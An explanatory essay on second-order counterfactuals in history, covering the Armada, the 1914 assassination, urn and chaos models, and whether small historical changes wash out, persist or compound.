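# Second-order counterfactuals: whether small changes to history are absorbed, persist or compound

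## What a second-order counterfactual is

A counterfactual history is an account of what would have followed if something in the past had been different. Suppose that Gavrilo Princip's shots in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Would Europe have stayed at peace, or would some other provocation have started the same war a little later? According to the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, most historians until quite recently leaned towards the second answer, picturing the Europe of 1914 as dry kindling that any match could have lit.

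A counterfactual's *antecedent* is the change it makes to the past, here a bullet that misses. Its *consequent* is the later outcome inferred from that change, here the absence of a world war. A *second-order counterfactual* is a further development that results from either one and may undo or redirect the change.

Historians who use counterfactuals generally want the antecedent to be a *minimal rewrite* that changes as little of the real past as possible. The rule goes back to Max Weber, who reasoned that the more a writer changes people's aims and circumstances, the harder it becomes to say how they would have behaved. A counterfactual in which the archduke survives Sarajevo meets the rule easily, as Lebow showed in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (*World Politics*, 2000). An accomplice of Princip's had already attacked the archduke that day and failed. Princip got his chance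 because the cars at the head of the procession took a wrong turn, and the archduke's car stopped in front of him while they backed up. If the procession had kept to its planned route, the archduke would have gone home alive. Another political scientist, Jack Levy, adds in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) that, beforehand, the assassination was more likely to fail than succeed.

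The philosopher Helen Zhao points out in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* that the rule does not settle which facts should change least. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that the American economy of 1890 would have been only slightly smaller without railways. Jon Elster objected that removing even this one technology means rewriting a great deal about how technology develops, because a country with nineteenth-century America's skills and needs would have developed railways or something that did the same job.

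A small antecedent can also have large or small consequences. A few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, but Frank Harvey has argued that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. Levy calls Harvey's study widely praised but contested. Levy's general point is that the minimal-rewrite rule applies only to the antecedent. The argument has to establish how far the consequent departs from real history.

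### After the consequent

Lebow observes that "the clock of history does not stop" when a counterfactual argument reaches its consequent, and that later developments can return events to the course from which the antecedent diverted them. The last of the article's eight criteria for a plausible counterfactual is therefore that the researcher should consider second-order counterfactuals.

The Spanish Armada is the worked example. In July 1588 Philip II of Spain sent 130 ships to meet an invasion army of 27,000 veterans in Flanders and escort it to Kent. Parker recounts in the lecture *1588* that the fleet anchored off Calais on 6 August, almost intact and thirty miles from the intended landing place at Margate. The fleet waited 36 hours for the army. Then English fireships scattered the Spanish ships, and a fierce battle followed.

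The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker have imagined the Armada succeeding, and Lebow retells their version. With better communication, different decisions by the commanders on the spot or more favorable weather, Spain gets an army ashore and almost certainly conquers England. If the counterfactual stopped here, a reader might conclude that England would have remained a Spanish possession. But Philip II dies (in fact he died in 1598), and the far less capable Philip III inherits an empire that was already overextended before it had to hold England. Martin and Parker believe the English throw the Spanish out fairly soon, after which the landing of 1588 no longer affects who governs England.

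The reversal needs no new accident, because Philip III would have come to the throne anyway and the empire was already under strain before the invasion. The conquest only adds to that strain. In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, by contrast, the aviator Charles Lindbergh, in thrall to the Nazis, beats Franklin Roosevelt in the 1940 election, and towards the end Roth returns history to its real course with what Lebow calls a deus ex machina. Critics found the device unconvincing. That may not matter in a novel, but a historian who argues that a change would be undone has to explain what would undo it.

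The antecedent, a landing, is the weaker part of the Armada story. As Parker explains, Dutch ships were blockading the small boats of the army in Flanders, and messages between the fleet and the army took too long. A landing needed several things to go right, so imagining one requires a much larger change to history than imagining a missed shot.

Lebow also warns that even a short occupation of England might have had lasting effects on European politics, or in areas that Martin and Parker did not consider. One possible example is the settlement of North America. The same article includes Parker's suggestion that the Armada's defeat opened the continent to settlement by northern Europeans and so made the United States possible. England founded Jamestown, its first lasting colony there, in 1607. If Spain had ruled in London through the 1590s and a few years beyond, other people might have held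 the coast of Virginia by the time the English regained their government.

### Where second-order counterfactuals come from

Lebow names four sources. The first is *enabling counterfactuals*, the changes needed to bring the antecedent about. One example is the claim that if Richard Nixon had been president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he would have ordered an air strike on the Soviet missiles instead of John F. Kennedy's naval blockade. For Nixon to be president, he must first win the 1960 election. He lost it very narrowly, but a win would still have required different political conditions at home and perhaps abroad, and those conditions might have changed American or Soviet policy before any missile left for Cuba.

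Other developments follow from the antecedent itself, and in the Nixon case one of them could undermine the consequent. The air strike is a reasonable guess, because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Robert McNamara as defence secretary to argue for restraint. But for the same reasons, Nixon might well have sent American forces to rescue the faltering Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, a US-backed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. If Castro had fallen, there would have been no communist Cuba in which to put missiles the following year. The intervention in 1961 lies off the path from Nixon's election to the air strike, but it would remove the conditions that the air strike requires.

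History does not return to its old course in this example. Castro is gone, and the Cold War goes on without the Cuban missile crisis, its most dangerous fortnight. Lebow also traces the side effects to a different defence secretary, who appoints a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, which leads to different promotions at every rank below. Individual officers' conduct mattered in the Berlin and Cuban crises, so these appointments could have mattered too, in ways nobody can trace.

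A change may also provoke a response that cancels it. Niall Ferguson argued that a more militaristic Germany, with a larger army, might have averted the First World War. Lebow replies by asking about France and Russia, since if each had enlarged its own army by only half as much, the German general staff would have been back where it started. This kind of reaction is a *restoring force*, a mechanism that pushes an outcome back towards where it was heading. Levy specifically says that a good counterfactual must allow for such strategic behaviour.

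Developments may also arise from the consequent, as when Philip III cannot hold a conquered England. The remaining source is interaction among all of these, which Lebow suggests might count as third-order counterfactuals. The Armada could provide an example. Philip II had convinced himself that the Dutch rebels held out only because England supported them. If he was right, conquering England ends the Dutch revolt, which frees Spanish troops to garrison England, and the occupation lasts longer than Martin and Parker expect. If he was wrong, the veterans who crossed to Kent have left the Netherlands thinly defended, and Spain has to fight two rebellions with one army. How long England stays Spanish then depends on events in Holland, which depend on how many soldiers Spain has to keep in England.

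Every development has consequences of its own, and Lebow concedes that trying to identify them all would lead to an infinite regress. He asks researchers only to name the most likely course of events that could undo the consequent or remove the value for which they chose it. Someone who imagines peace in 1914, for example, usually cares about what followed the First World War, namely the dictatorships and the Second World War. If those would have come about in another way, the peace of 1914 could still hold, but it would not have prevented the events that made it important to the argument.

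This keeps the task finite but leaves the researcher to judge what is "likeliest", which is a significant drawback. Lebow cites a survey of international relations specialists that he carried out with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those most attached to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the most likely to invoke second-order counterfactuals that return history to its actual course. People whose theories imply that an outcome was bound to happen will readily find a reason why it would have happened anyway. That reason may be sound, but it needs its own evidence, just as the original counterfactual did.

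A *close-call counterfactual* is the claim that an event which did not happen almost did. Tetlock wrote in 1998 that people use such claims to defend their beliefs when events go against them. A forecaster who wrongly predicted a coup, for example, might argue that it would have happened but for one wavering regiment. A second-order counterfactual instead concerns what happens after an imagined history has diverged from the real one. Levy also calls second-order counterfactuals "redirecting counterfactuals", which makes the difference clearer.

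### Absorbed, persists, compounds

At any date, the effect of a change is the difference in some outcome between the real and the imagined history. If the difference shrinks towards zero over time, the change is *absorbed*, or washes out. If it stays about the same size, the change *persists*. If it grows, the change *compounds*. Mathematical models give each pattern an exact form, but historical examples are enough to tell the patterns apart.

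In Martin and Parker's account, Spanish rule over England is absorbed. Lebow illustrates persistence with an example from the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama. A settler on the American plains wakes to an especially beautiful morning, takes it as a sign and stays, and a city grows up on the spot. On a duller day, the city would have grown up somewhere else and stayed there. A researcher a century later could never discover why the city stands where it does, because the weather of one morning leaves no trace. Some lasting changes may therefore be missing from the historical record.

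The Dutch revolt is an example of compounding. In 1572 the Duke of Alba, the Spanish commander in the Netherlands, fell ill, and his inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem. The son refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the rebellion. Philip II blamed the English for the rebels' endurance and sent the Armada against them. If Parker is right, the Armada's defeat opened North America, and so Alba's illness helped determine who settled it.

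Lebow calculates how improbable such a long chain is. If each step has an even chance, given the ones before it, five steps together have a probability of 0.5 to the fifth power, about 3 per cent, and eight steps about 0.4 per cent. These low figures mean that one particular imagined world was unlikely. They don't show that small changes rarely matter, because the remaining probability covers every other world, including many that also differ from ours. Anyone proposing a counterfactual should therefore specify whether it concerns one specific world, a group of worlds with some feature in common, or any world that differs from the real one in a stated respect. Lebow suspects that many changes, perhaps most, fade with time, but does not measure this.

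A writer has to name an outcome and a time horizon before judging whether a change is absorbed, persists or compounds. Levy asks of the 1914 case whether "no war" means no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and whether it means none that summer or none for several years. Suppose Princip misses and a different crisis starts a general European war in 1916. The change is completely absorbed if the outcome is "a general war by 1920", but it prevents the outcome "war in the summer of 1914". It persists if the outcome is "who died", because a war that begins two years later, with different battles and different men of military age, kills different people, and no later event can undo that.

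Whether a change persists or is absorbed can depend on the time horizon, even when the outcome being compared is the same. A successful Armada would have changed who governed England in 1590 but, if Martin and Parker are right, not who governed it in 1650.

Changes of date need separate treatment, because a delayed event is easily mistaken for one that was prevented or one that didn't change at all. Lebow makes this distinction for nuclear weapons. Preventing them would require massive changes to a century of science and politics, but small, plausible changes could have altered when they arrived. Suppose the first bomb had been ready in 1948 instead of 1945. If the question is whether nuclear weapons exist in 1960, the delay is absorbed, because only the date of their arrival has changed. But for the war against Japan the delay is a change of kind, because by 1948 the war would very probably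 have ended some other way, with Hiroshima left standing.

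## What formal models say about decay, persistence and growth

The simplest model of a change's effect multiplies the gap between the real history and the imagined one by a constant factor, *a*, each year, so after *t* years the gap is *a* to the power *t* times its original size. If *a* is 0.8, the gap halves in about 3.1 years, and 11 per cent of it is left after ten years. If *a* is 1.2, the gap grows about sixfold in ten years. If *a* is 1, the gap stays the same size.

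Restoring forces bring *a* below 1. If a rival closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year, *a* is 0.8. An advantage that reinforces itself, such as a lead in sales that pays for better products, raises *a* above 1, but not indefinitely. A lead of one percentage point in market share, multiplied by 1.2 each year, would pass 100 points, the most possible, in the twenty-sixth year. Anyone who claims that a change compounds therefore has to explain both how fast it grows and where the growth stops.

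Small differences in *a* have large effects over long periods. After fifty years, an annual factor of 0.98 leaves 36 per cent of the gap, while a factor of 1.02 makes it 2.7 times as large. Hardly any historical record would be good enough to tell the two apart after one year.

Whether a difference compounds or persists can also depend on the units. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year and one starts 1 per cent smaller, the difference in their output, measured in money, more than quadruples over fifty years. The difference persists unchanged as a ratio or a delay, because the smaller economy is still 1 per cent smaller and about four months behind.

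### Early draws from an urn

With a constant multiplier, a gap changes at the same rate whenever it opens. In many processes, though, an early accident matters far more than a late one. The standard model of this is Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

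If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the share of red is 2/3. The next draw raises that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is still 2/3, and the same holds for every later draw. If the first draw had been blue, the expected share would have been 1/3 throughout. The first draw therefore changes the expected share of red by one third, and this difference neither shrinks nor grows with later draws.

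In any single run, the share of red fluctuates before settling, and it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. A red first draw permanently shifts the odds toward red, but blue still has a one in four chance of ending up in the majority.

If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected final share of red from 50 to 50.5 per cent, compared with a rise of 17 points at the start. In about nineteen runs out of twenty, the share will settle between 40 and 60 per cent. The urn is an example of *path dependence*, in which early events have a lasting effect on which outcome a process reaches.

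In an urn model, the lasting effect of the first draw depends on the rule for adding balls. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share of red returns to one half, and the first draw is absorbed. If the leading colour is drawn more often than its share of the balls would predict, one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn. Some economists believe that one keyboard layout came to dominate in this way. Experimental song markets, in which listeners can see what others have downloaded, closely resemble these urn models.

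### Weather and climate

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied systems in which a change can compound in one respect while being absorbed in another. In 1961 Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the machine had been using 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months the new weather bore no resemblance to the old. Two years later Lorenz published a much simpler model, of a fluid heated from below:

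dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed and direction in which the fluid turns over, y and z describe differences in temperature, and ρ is the strength of the heating. Lorenz set ρ at 28, where a small gap between two runs grows, on average, about two and a half times in each unit of time. After fifteen units, a gap of one millionth has grown to about 1. Since x swings between roughly −20 and 20, a few units later the state of one run no longer helps predict the state of the other. But the long-run average of z is about 23.5 in both runs.

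In real weather too, a change can compound in the details but be absorbed in the aggregate. A gust of wind today may alter which days in November are wet, but not whether November is usually wetter than July.

Lowering only ρ, which represents the strength of the heating, makes the same equations behave quite differently. At ρ = 0.5 the fluid comes to rest however it started, so every change is absorbed. At ρ = 10 it settles into a steady rotation in one direction or the other, and a small change at the start can permanently determine which.

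Lorenz later remarked that if a butterfly's wings can help to start a tornado, they can equally well help to prevent one. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, distinguishes two tests for a cause: whether it makes the effect more probable, and whether changing it would change what happens. A cock's crow accompanies sunrise but fails the second test, since silencing the bird would not delay the sun. A butterfly's flight is nearly the opposite case, because it may change whether a tornado forms on a given day but gives nobody who sees it a reason to expect one. It is therefore much easier to show that a small event changed what happened than to identify the change.

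Human reproduction is a strong reason to think that small changes compound in the details of history, as they do in weather. *How fragile was history?* argues that which child a couple conceives is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. If a delayed train changes the moment of conception, a different child is born, who goes on to disturb other people's days. After a few generations the population could consist of entirely different individuals, though the number of births might hardly have changed.

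Aggregates absorb such changes only if no single detail has a large effect, as with a birth rate, which averages over millions of people. In a dictatorship, however, one person's character can become national policy. The same essay points out that the rise of the Nazi party and the conduct of the war seem to have depended heavily on whether Hitler was alive and in charge.

### Replaceable catalysts

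A *catalyst* is an event that triggers an outcome other causes have made possible. Lebow argues that major transformations of the international system needed catalysts, that these catalysts had causes separate from the underlying ones, and that a minimal rewrite of history could easily have removed them. Whether removing one would have changed the outcome depends on how soon another would have come along and how long conditions would have allowed a catalyst to work, a period called the *window*.

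Suppose catalysts arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, each has a probability *p* of producing the outcome, and the window stays open for *T* years. The expected number of successful catalysts is then λ*pT*. For events that arrive independently, the chance of getting none is exp(−λ*pT*), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The probability of at least one success is

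P = 1 − exp(−λ*pT*)

The same underlying tensions can make an outcome probable or improbable, depending on how long they last. If there are two catalysts a year and each has a one-in-four chance of triggering the outcome, the chance of a replacement is 22 per cent over six months and reaches one half after about seventeen months. It is 78 per cent over three years and 95 per cent over six.

The formula assumes that a failed catalyst changes nothing. But a diplomatic crisis that passes may lower *p* by teaching governments how to settle the next one, or raise it by convincing the losing side not to give way again. Historians disagree about which of these effects the crises before 1914 had.

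Uncertainty about *p* also lowers P. Suppose a historian thinks the chance per catalyst is equally likely to be 45 per cent or 5 per cent. The average is still 25 per cent, but P over three years is 93 per cent in one case and 26 per cent in the other. These average 60 per cent, compared with the 78 per cent obtained by using 25 per cent for *p*. The average is lower because P rises more slowly as *p* increases, so the high estimate adds less to P than the low one takes away. A historian who enters only a best guess for *p* will therefore overstate how likely history was to return to its course.

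### Washing out

Random events can also cancel the effect of a change. This possibility matters in the debate over *longtermism*, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. One objection is that the effects of present actions disappear long before then, so we should choose actions based on their near-term effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a version of this objection "persistence skepticism" and builds a model to test it.

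In one model, an intervention puts the world in state S when it would otherwise have been in not-S. "Exogenous nullifying events" then occur at a constant rate of *r* a year. Some take the world out of S, and others would have brought S about without the intervention. After either kind, the intervention no longer makes a difference. The probability that none has occurred by year *t* is exp(−*rt*), so this is also the expected share of the original effect that survives. After a century, that share is 37 per cent if the rate is 1 per cent a year, and 90 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

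Writers of counterfactuals easily overlook events that would have brought S about anyway. Suppose a reformer founds an institution that later governments have a 1 per cent chance of abolishing each year. On that figure alone, the reform has a half-life of 69 years. But if, without the reformer, someone else would have had a 4 per cent chance each year of founding the same institution, *r* is 5 per cent and the reformer's effect has a half-life of 14 years, though the institution itself may last much longer.

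On average this produces the same curve as the constant multiplier, since a rate of 0.22 a year corresponds to *a* = 0.8. But in a single history, the effect in Tarsney's model stays at full strength until something cancels it, rather than fading gradually as it does with a constant multiplier.

Tarsney applies the model to a philanthropist who can spend a million dollars on public health in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes that the far future begins in a thousand years and that the money raises humanity's chance of surviving until then by two in a hundred trillion, a deliberately low estimate. If humanity settles other stars, spending on extinction risk has the higher expected value as long as *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event in about 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in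 about 83 million years.

Those thresholds depend on the guesses for the other parameters. The threshold for a humanity that stays in the solar system rises to about 0.006 if the money is assumed to achieve more and the solar system is assumed to eventually support a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does today. Tarsney calls *r* both the most consequential parameter and the hardest to estimate. For some values of *r*, dividing it by ten multiplies the value of the intervention by ten thousand.

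Tarsney concludes that if one simply maximises expected value, even a small credence in very low rates of nullification is enough to make the case for longtermism. But that case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people consider a poor basis for a decision. Tarsney also expects *r* to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. The washing-out hypothesis could therefore be right about most political changes, with a few exceptions.

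Uncertainty about *r* makes a change more likely to survive than the average rate implies. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year. At the average rate, about 5 per cent, a change would have an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty years. Averaging the survival probabilities for the two rates gives 48 per cent, because a change with the lower rate is almost sure to last that long. A change that has lasted fifty years very probably has the lower rate, so its expected rate of cancellation from then on is much lower than it was at the start.

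A change can persist without being important. Tarsney notes that anyone can make a difference lasting a million years by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, though that difference would matter to nobody.

### One chain or many routes

Lebow calculates that five steps, each with even odds, have only about a 3 per cent chance of all happening. He illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant example. Mozart lives to sixty-five and develops a new style that offers an alternative to romanticism. Other artists take it up, romanticism loses ground, nationalism stays milder, and Europe avoids both world wars and the Holocaust. Each step may seem reasonable given the one before, but the whole sequence is very improbable, and adding detail to make it more vivid would make it even less probable.

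If Mozart had lived longer, the twentieth century might still have been different in some other way. The actual sequence of events from his death in 1791 to the war of 1914 was also just one of many possible sequences, and in 1791 that exact sequence was very unlikely.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that history would have returned to its course. If the return requires five particular events, each at even odds, it too has a probability of 3 per cent, and "it would have happened anyway" is as fanciful as the story about Mozart. A return becomes likely only if many separate routes lead back. With ten independent routes of 3 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. With fifty it is 80 per cent, and with a hundred, 96 per cent. The catalyst formula describes the most favourable case, in which every route is a single step long and new routes keep appearing.

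The routes have to be independent, though. A long list of possible causes is weak evidence that a war was inevitable if they all depend on the same government's decision. Suppose there are a hundred ways a war could start, but all of them require one particular government to choose war, and the chance that it does is one half. The probability of war then cannot exceed one half, however long the list is.

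A single chain of events can also be likely to return history to its original course if each step is nearly certain. Five steps that are each 95 per cent likely have a 77 per cent chance of all happening. Martin and Parker's account of the Armada relies partly on this, since the heir was already alive and the empire already overextended. The number of steps is therefore less informative than how likely each step was, given the ones before it.

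### Necessity as insensitivity

These results suggest what it could mean for an event to have been bound to happen. In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that an outcome is contingent to the extent that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the extent that it is not. On this view, an outcome is more necessary the wider the range of starting points that would have led to it.

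The definition separates necessity from causation, since every event may have causes, whether or not it would still have happened if those causes had been slightly different. In *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, Alexander Maar (2014) makes a similar point about accidents. Edward Gibbon thought the Ottoman sultan Bayezid I might have conquered most of central Europe if he had not suffered from gout. Politically, the gout was an accident, but it had ordinary medical causes, so examples like this do not refute determinism.

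The definition also distinguishes contingency from chance. Lorenz's equations contain no randomness, but the state they reach is extremely contingent. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin are random, but the share of heads will fall between 49 and 51 per cent about nineteen times out of twenty, whatever happens on the first toss. Ben-Menahem also credits the definition with allowing for tendencies in history without supposing that history has a goal, and with leaving room for human action to make a difference without first settling the problem of free will.

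Veli Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, explains that Ben-Menahem's account covers sensitivity to intervening factors as well as to initial conditions. Virmajoki's example is the 1919 eclipse, during which the British astronomer Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and confirmed Einstein's prediction. The confirmation was contingent on initial conditions because it depended on Eddington, a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German science after the war, and few of his colleagues had any such motive. It was also contingent on intervening factors, since bad weather on the day would have prevented the observation.

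The 1919 confirmation looks less contingent when described more broadly. American astronomers obtained a similar result from the 1922 eclipse, so "someone confirms the prediction by 1925" would probably still have been true if the day had been cloudy in 1919. Ben-Menahem's later chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability and links them to how an event is described. Historians who disagree about whether something was inevitable may just be describing it differently.

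Necessity in this sense can also change over time. The final share of red could be almost anything when an urn holds two balls, but it is almost settled when the urn holds a thousand. Whether an outcome was inevitable therefore depends on the date from which we judge it, as well as on how we describe it.

Sensitivity to small changes depends on which changes count as small, and historians have no standard measure for this. Moving a bullet by ten centimetres is a tiny physical change but may be an enormous political one. Virmajoki argues that philosophers have worried too much about choosing the antecedent and too little about the harder problem of tracing what follows from it. Ben-Menahem's definition clarifies what a claim of necessity means, but finding out whether the claim is true still requires tracing those consequences.

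### Is history chaotic?

In 1991 two articles in the journal *History and Theory* argued that history resembles the systems Lorenz studied. In one of them, *Chaos, History, and Narrative*, the philosopher George Reisch responded to Carl Hempel, who had proposed that historians explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. Reisch accepted that such laws might exist but argued that they would be nonlinear, so an explanation covering a long period would need impossibly exact knowledge of the starting conditions.

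In a hypothetical case where errors double every year, explaining an outcome twenty years later requires starting data about a million times more precise than the result, while explaining an outcome one year later requires data only twice as precise. Reisch concluded that historians have to divide a long period into short consecutive scenes and explain each from the one before, which is roughly what a narrative already does.

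The economic historian McCloskey reached a similar view in *History, Differential Equations, and the Problem of Narration* (1991) by comparing differential equations to stories, since both describe how one moment leads to the next. In nonlinear equations, a small cause can have a large effect, so engineers and historians alike seldom know the starting conditions well enough to explain what followed.

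Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman, in *Chaos, Clio, and Scientific Illusions of Understanding* (1995), rejected the comparison between chaos theory and history. They distinguished two claims, that chaos theory can model and so explain historical events, and that the analogy removes the reason for separating history from the sciences. They argued that both fail because terms such as "sensitivity to initial conditions" have a precise meaning only within a mathematical theory. Outside such a theory, in their view, chaos is "at best, an extremely loose heuristic" that can mislead people into thinking they have explained something.

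Reisch replied in the same issue that the objection goes too far, because it would equally rule out explanations that borrow concepts from linear science. Reisch also explored the idea that complexity may be local, present only at some times and places. Michael Shermer, also in that issue, went further and defended a chaotic model of historical sequences.

Roth and Ryckman have the stronger argument about explanation. Nobody has written equations for European diplomacy or measured how fast small differences in it grow. Maciej Gablankowski's *Chaos i historia* (2006) reviewed the discussion and found that attempts to combine chaos theory with history had produced no results, though he thought the theory might still help historians analyse causes. Maar rejects the idea that counterfactuals show history to be chaotic, but thinks historians can use them to make clear how sensitive they think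 an event was to changes in its causes.

Three points survive the criticism. A large event need not have a large cause, so historians cannot dismiss a cause just because it is small. Explanations that span long periods are safer when broken into short steps. And if sensitivity is local, as Reisch suggested, it is more useful to ask whether a particular outcome was sensitive at a particular time than whether history as a whole is chaotic. McCloskey took this practical view in *Little Things Matter*, a review of Robert Fogel's book on American slavery, crediting Fogel with acknowledging the chaos while continuing to model and measure.

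Roth and Ryckman's warning also applies to people who think history is stable. The psychologist Trevor Harley, writing mainly about the origins of the First World War, suggests that some outcomes are robust across different starting conditions and speaks of "dynamic historical attractors". In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points, and a mathematician can prove that one exists. A historian who uses the word for a war has to show that different starting points would have led to it.

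### Where the numbers come from

All of these models derive their conclusions from assumed rates and probabilities, which historians have to find elsewhere. Daniel Nolan, in *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*, describes the fear that many of the facts relevant to a historical counterfactual are out of reach of today's researchers. Expressing the argument as a formula does not remove that difficulty.

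A single history is especially poor evidence. Suppose an old urn is 80 per cent red. Red may have had an advantage from the start, but an urn that began with one ball of each colour, where neither had an advantage, will also end up at least 80 per cent red in one run out of five. The final share alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require seeing the early draws, or many urns.

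The catalyst formula has the same weakness. A historian might ask what would have happened without a crisis that led to war, when five earlier crises had passed peacefully. If each crisis had a 25 per cent chance of causing a war, the probability of five peaceful ones was 24 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 59 per cent. The record fits the lower figure better but is compatible with both. With two crises a year and a three-year window, the chance that another crisis would have brought war is 78 per cent if each had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, and 45 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance. To choose between these estimates, the historian has to examine how close each crisis came to war, whether each made the next more dangerous, and how long the conditions for war would have lasted.

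## Would war have come without the Sarajevo assassination?

The British historian F. H. Hinsley thought that if the Sarajevo crisis had not started a great war, some other crisis would have done so before long. Princip, who had good reason to want this to be true, apparently agreed. Yoav Tenembaum, in an article for the American Historical Association (2015), repeats a story that when someone asked Princip in prison how it felt to be responsible for so many deaths, he answered that Germany would otherwise have found another excuse.

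Tenembaum separates the claim that war *would* have come anyway, which rules out chance, from the claim that it *might* have. The second claim leaves open how likely war was, how soon it would have come, and which war it would have been. Hinsley's claim covers any great war, but it is harder to show that essentially the same war would have come, with Britain, France and Russia fighting Germany and Austria-Hungary. Britain went to war after Germany invaded Belgium, and a war that began in some other way might not have involved Britain.

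*Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) brings together the main opponents in this debate, who disagree less about the events of July 1914 than about how easily another event could have taken the assassination's place.

### Streetcars

The streetcar metaphor comes from the Vietnam War. In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked a barracks of American military advisers at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum urging sustained bombing of North Vietnam in response. Bundy later acknowledged that he thought of Pleikus as streetcars, because the Viet Cong attacked so regularly that he could count on a pretext whenever the moment was right to persuade the president.

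The *streetcar argument* is the claim that if one catalyst had been missing, another would soon have taken its place. It holds only if incidents occur regularly and someone like Bundy has already decided what to do and is waiting for an occasion to do it.

William Thompson, a political scientist, bases his explanation of the war on Europe's interlocking rivalries in an article called *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* and a chapter for Goertz and Levy. Austria-Hungary was at odds with Serbia and Russia, Russia with Germany, and Germany with France and Britain, so a quarrel between any two could draw in the rest. Thompson treats the war as a "system accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied disasters in nuclear plants and other complex installations. When many parts of a system affect one another in unexpected ways, some small fault will sooner or later cause a large failure,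 though nobody can predict which fault it will be.

The rivalries would certainly have kept producing incidents. Evans (2014), in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, a review of Lebow's book of the same name, points out that Balkan nationalism had already brought Austria-Hungary and Russia to the brink of fighting in the winter of 1912–13. The conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have continued, and perhaps deepened, if the archduke had lived. But the 1912–13 crisis ended without a war between the great powers, so it is evidence both that potential triggers for war kept arising and that governments could let one pass.

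### Schroeder's unavoidable war

Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, accepts that the assassination involved a great deal of chance and that ministers could have decided differently in July, but he still calls the war unavoidable. His argument does not depend on anybody looking for a pretext.

Schroeder's argument in Goertz and Levy begins with the peace. No European great powers had fought each other since 1871, and there had been no general war since 1815. He thinks such a long peace needs a cause as much as a war does. Governments had actively maintained it, but by 1914 they were no longer taking the steps that peace required, because those steps had become unthinkable to their leaders. Schroeder compares the situation to driving an old car with faulty brakes down a steep mountain road. A crash becomes certain only once the driver has missed enough chances to prevent it.

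The usual view is that Germany and Austria-Hungary chose to gamble in 1914 when they could have protected themselves peacefully. Schroeder observes that this is itself a counterfactual, and historians who rely on it have rarely tested it. He doubts it because for a quarter of a century other powers had taken risks and profited while Germany and Austria-Hungary had not. France backed down before Britain at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, then obtained the colonial bargain it wanted. Russia lost a war with Japan and went through a revolution in 1905, but by 1914 it was pressing forward again in the Balkans. Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1911 and kept its gains. Germany tried both pressuring France over Morocco and working with France there, and neither worked.

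Austria-Hungary was in the worst position. It could not rely on its allies Italy and Romania, it had fallen far behind in the arms race, and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 had strengthened Serbia and almost expelled the Ottomans from Europe. Its rivals had no wish to rescue it. None of this would have changed if the assassin had missed. If Schroeder is right, Austria-Hungary's continuing decline would eventually have led it to risk war over something else.

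Schroeder thinks some of history is less stable than this. He argues that a French victory at Waterloo in 1815 could not have changed the outcome of the war, because Napoleon's enemies had far larger forces and were determined to go on. But it would have had a lasting effect on the peace, because it would almost certainly have wrecked the moderate settlement his enemies had just concluded in Vienna and led to a harsher, less stable one.

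The weakness of the argument about 1914 is that it doesn't establish when war would have come. A declining power may risk war next year or in twenty years, and in the meantime it may reform, break up or find new allies. The Ottoman Empire had been in decline for most of a century, and the great powers had fought each other over it only once, in the Crimean War. Schroeder also grants that the powers' old habit of settling crises together partly survived through the Balkan Wars. To call the war unavoidable in 1914, he has to show that what was left of this habit would not have survived the next crisis.

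### Three chains and a catalyst

Lebow agrees that Europe was prone to war in 1914 but attributes this to three largely separate chains of causes that happened to coincide. The first was Germany's fear of fighting France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would defeat France before Russia could advance far into Prussia, but new Russian railways could make that impossible. The second was the Balkan upheavals that alarmed Austria-Hungary's leaders. The third was Russia's humiliation in 1909, when it had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russia's leaders then resolved not to back down again.

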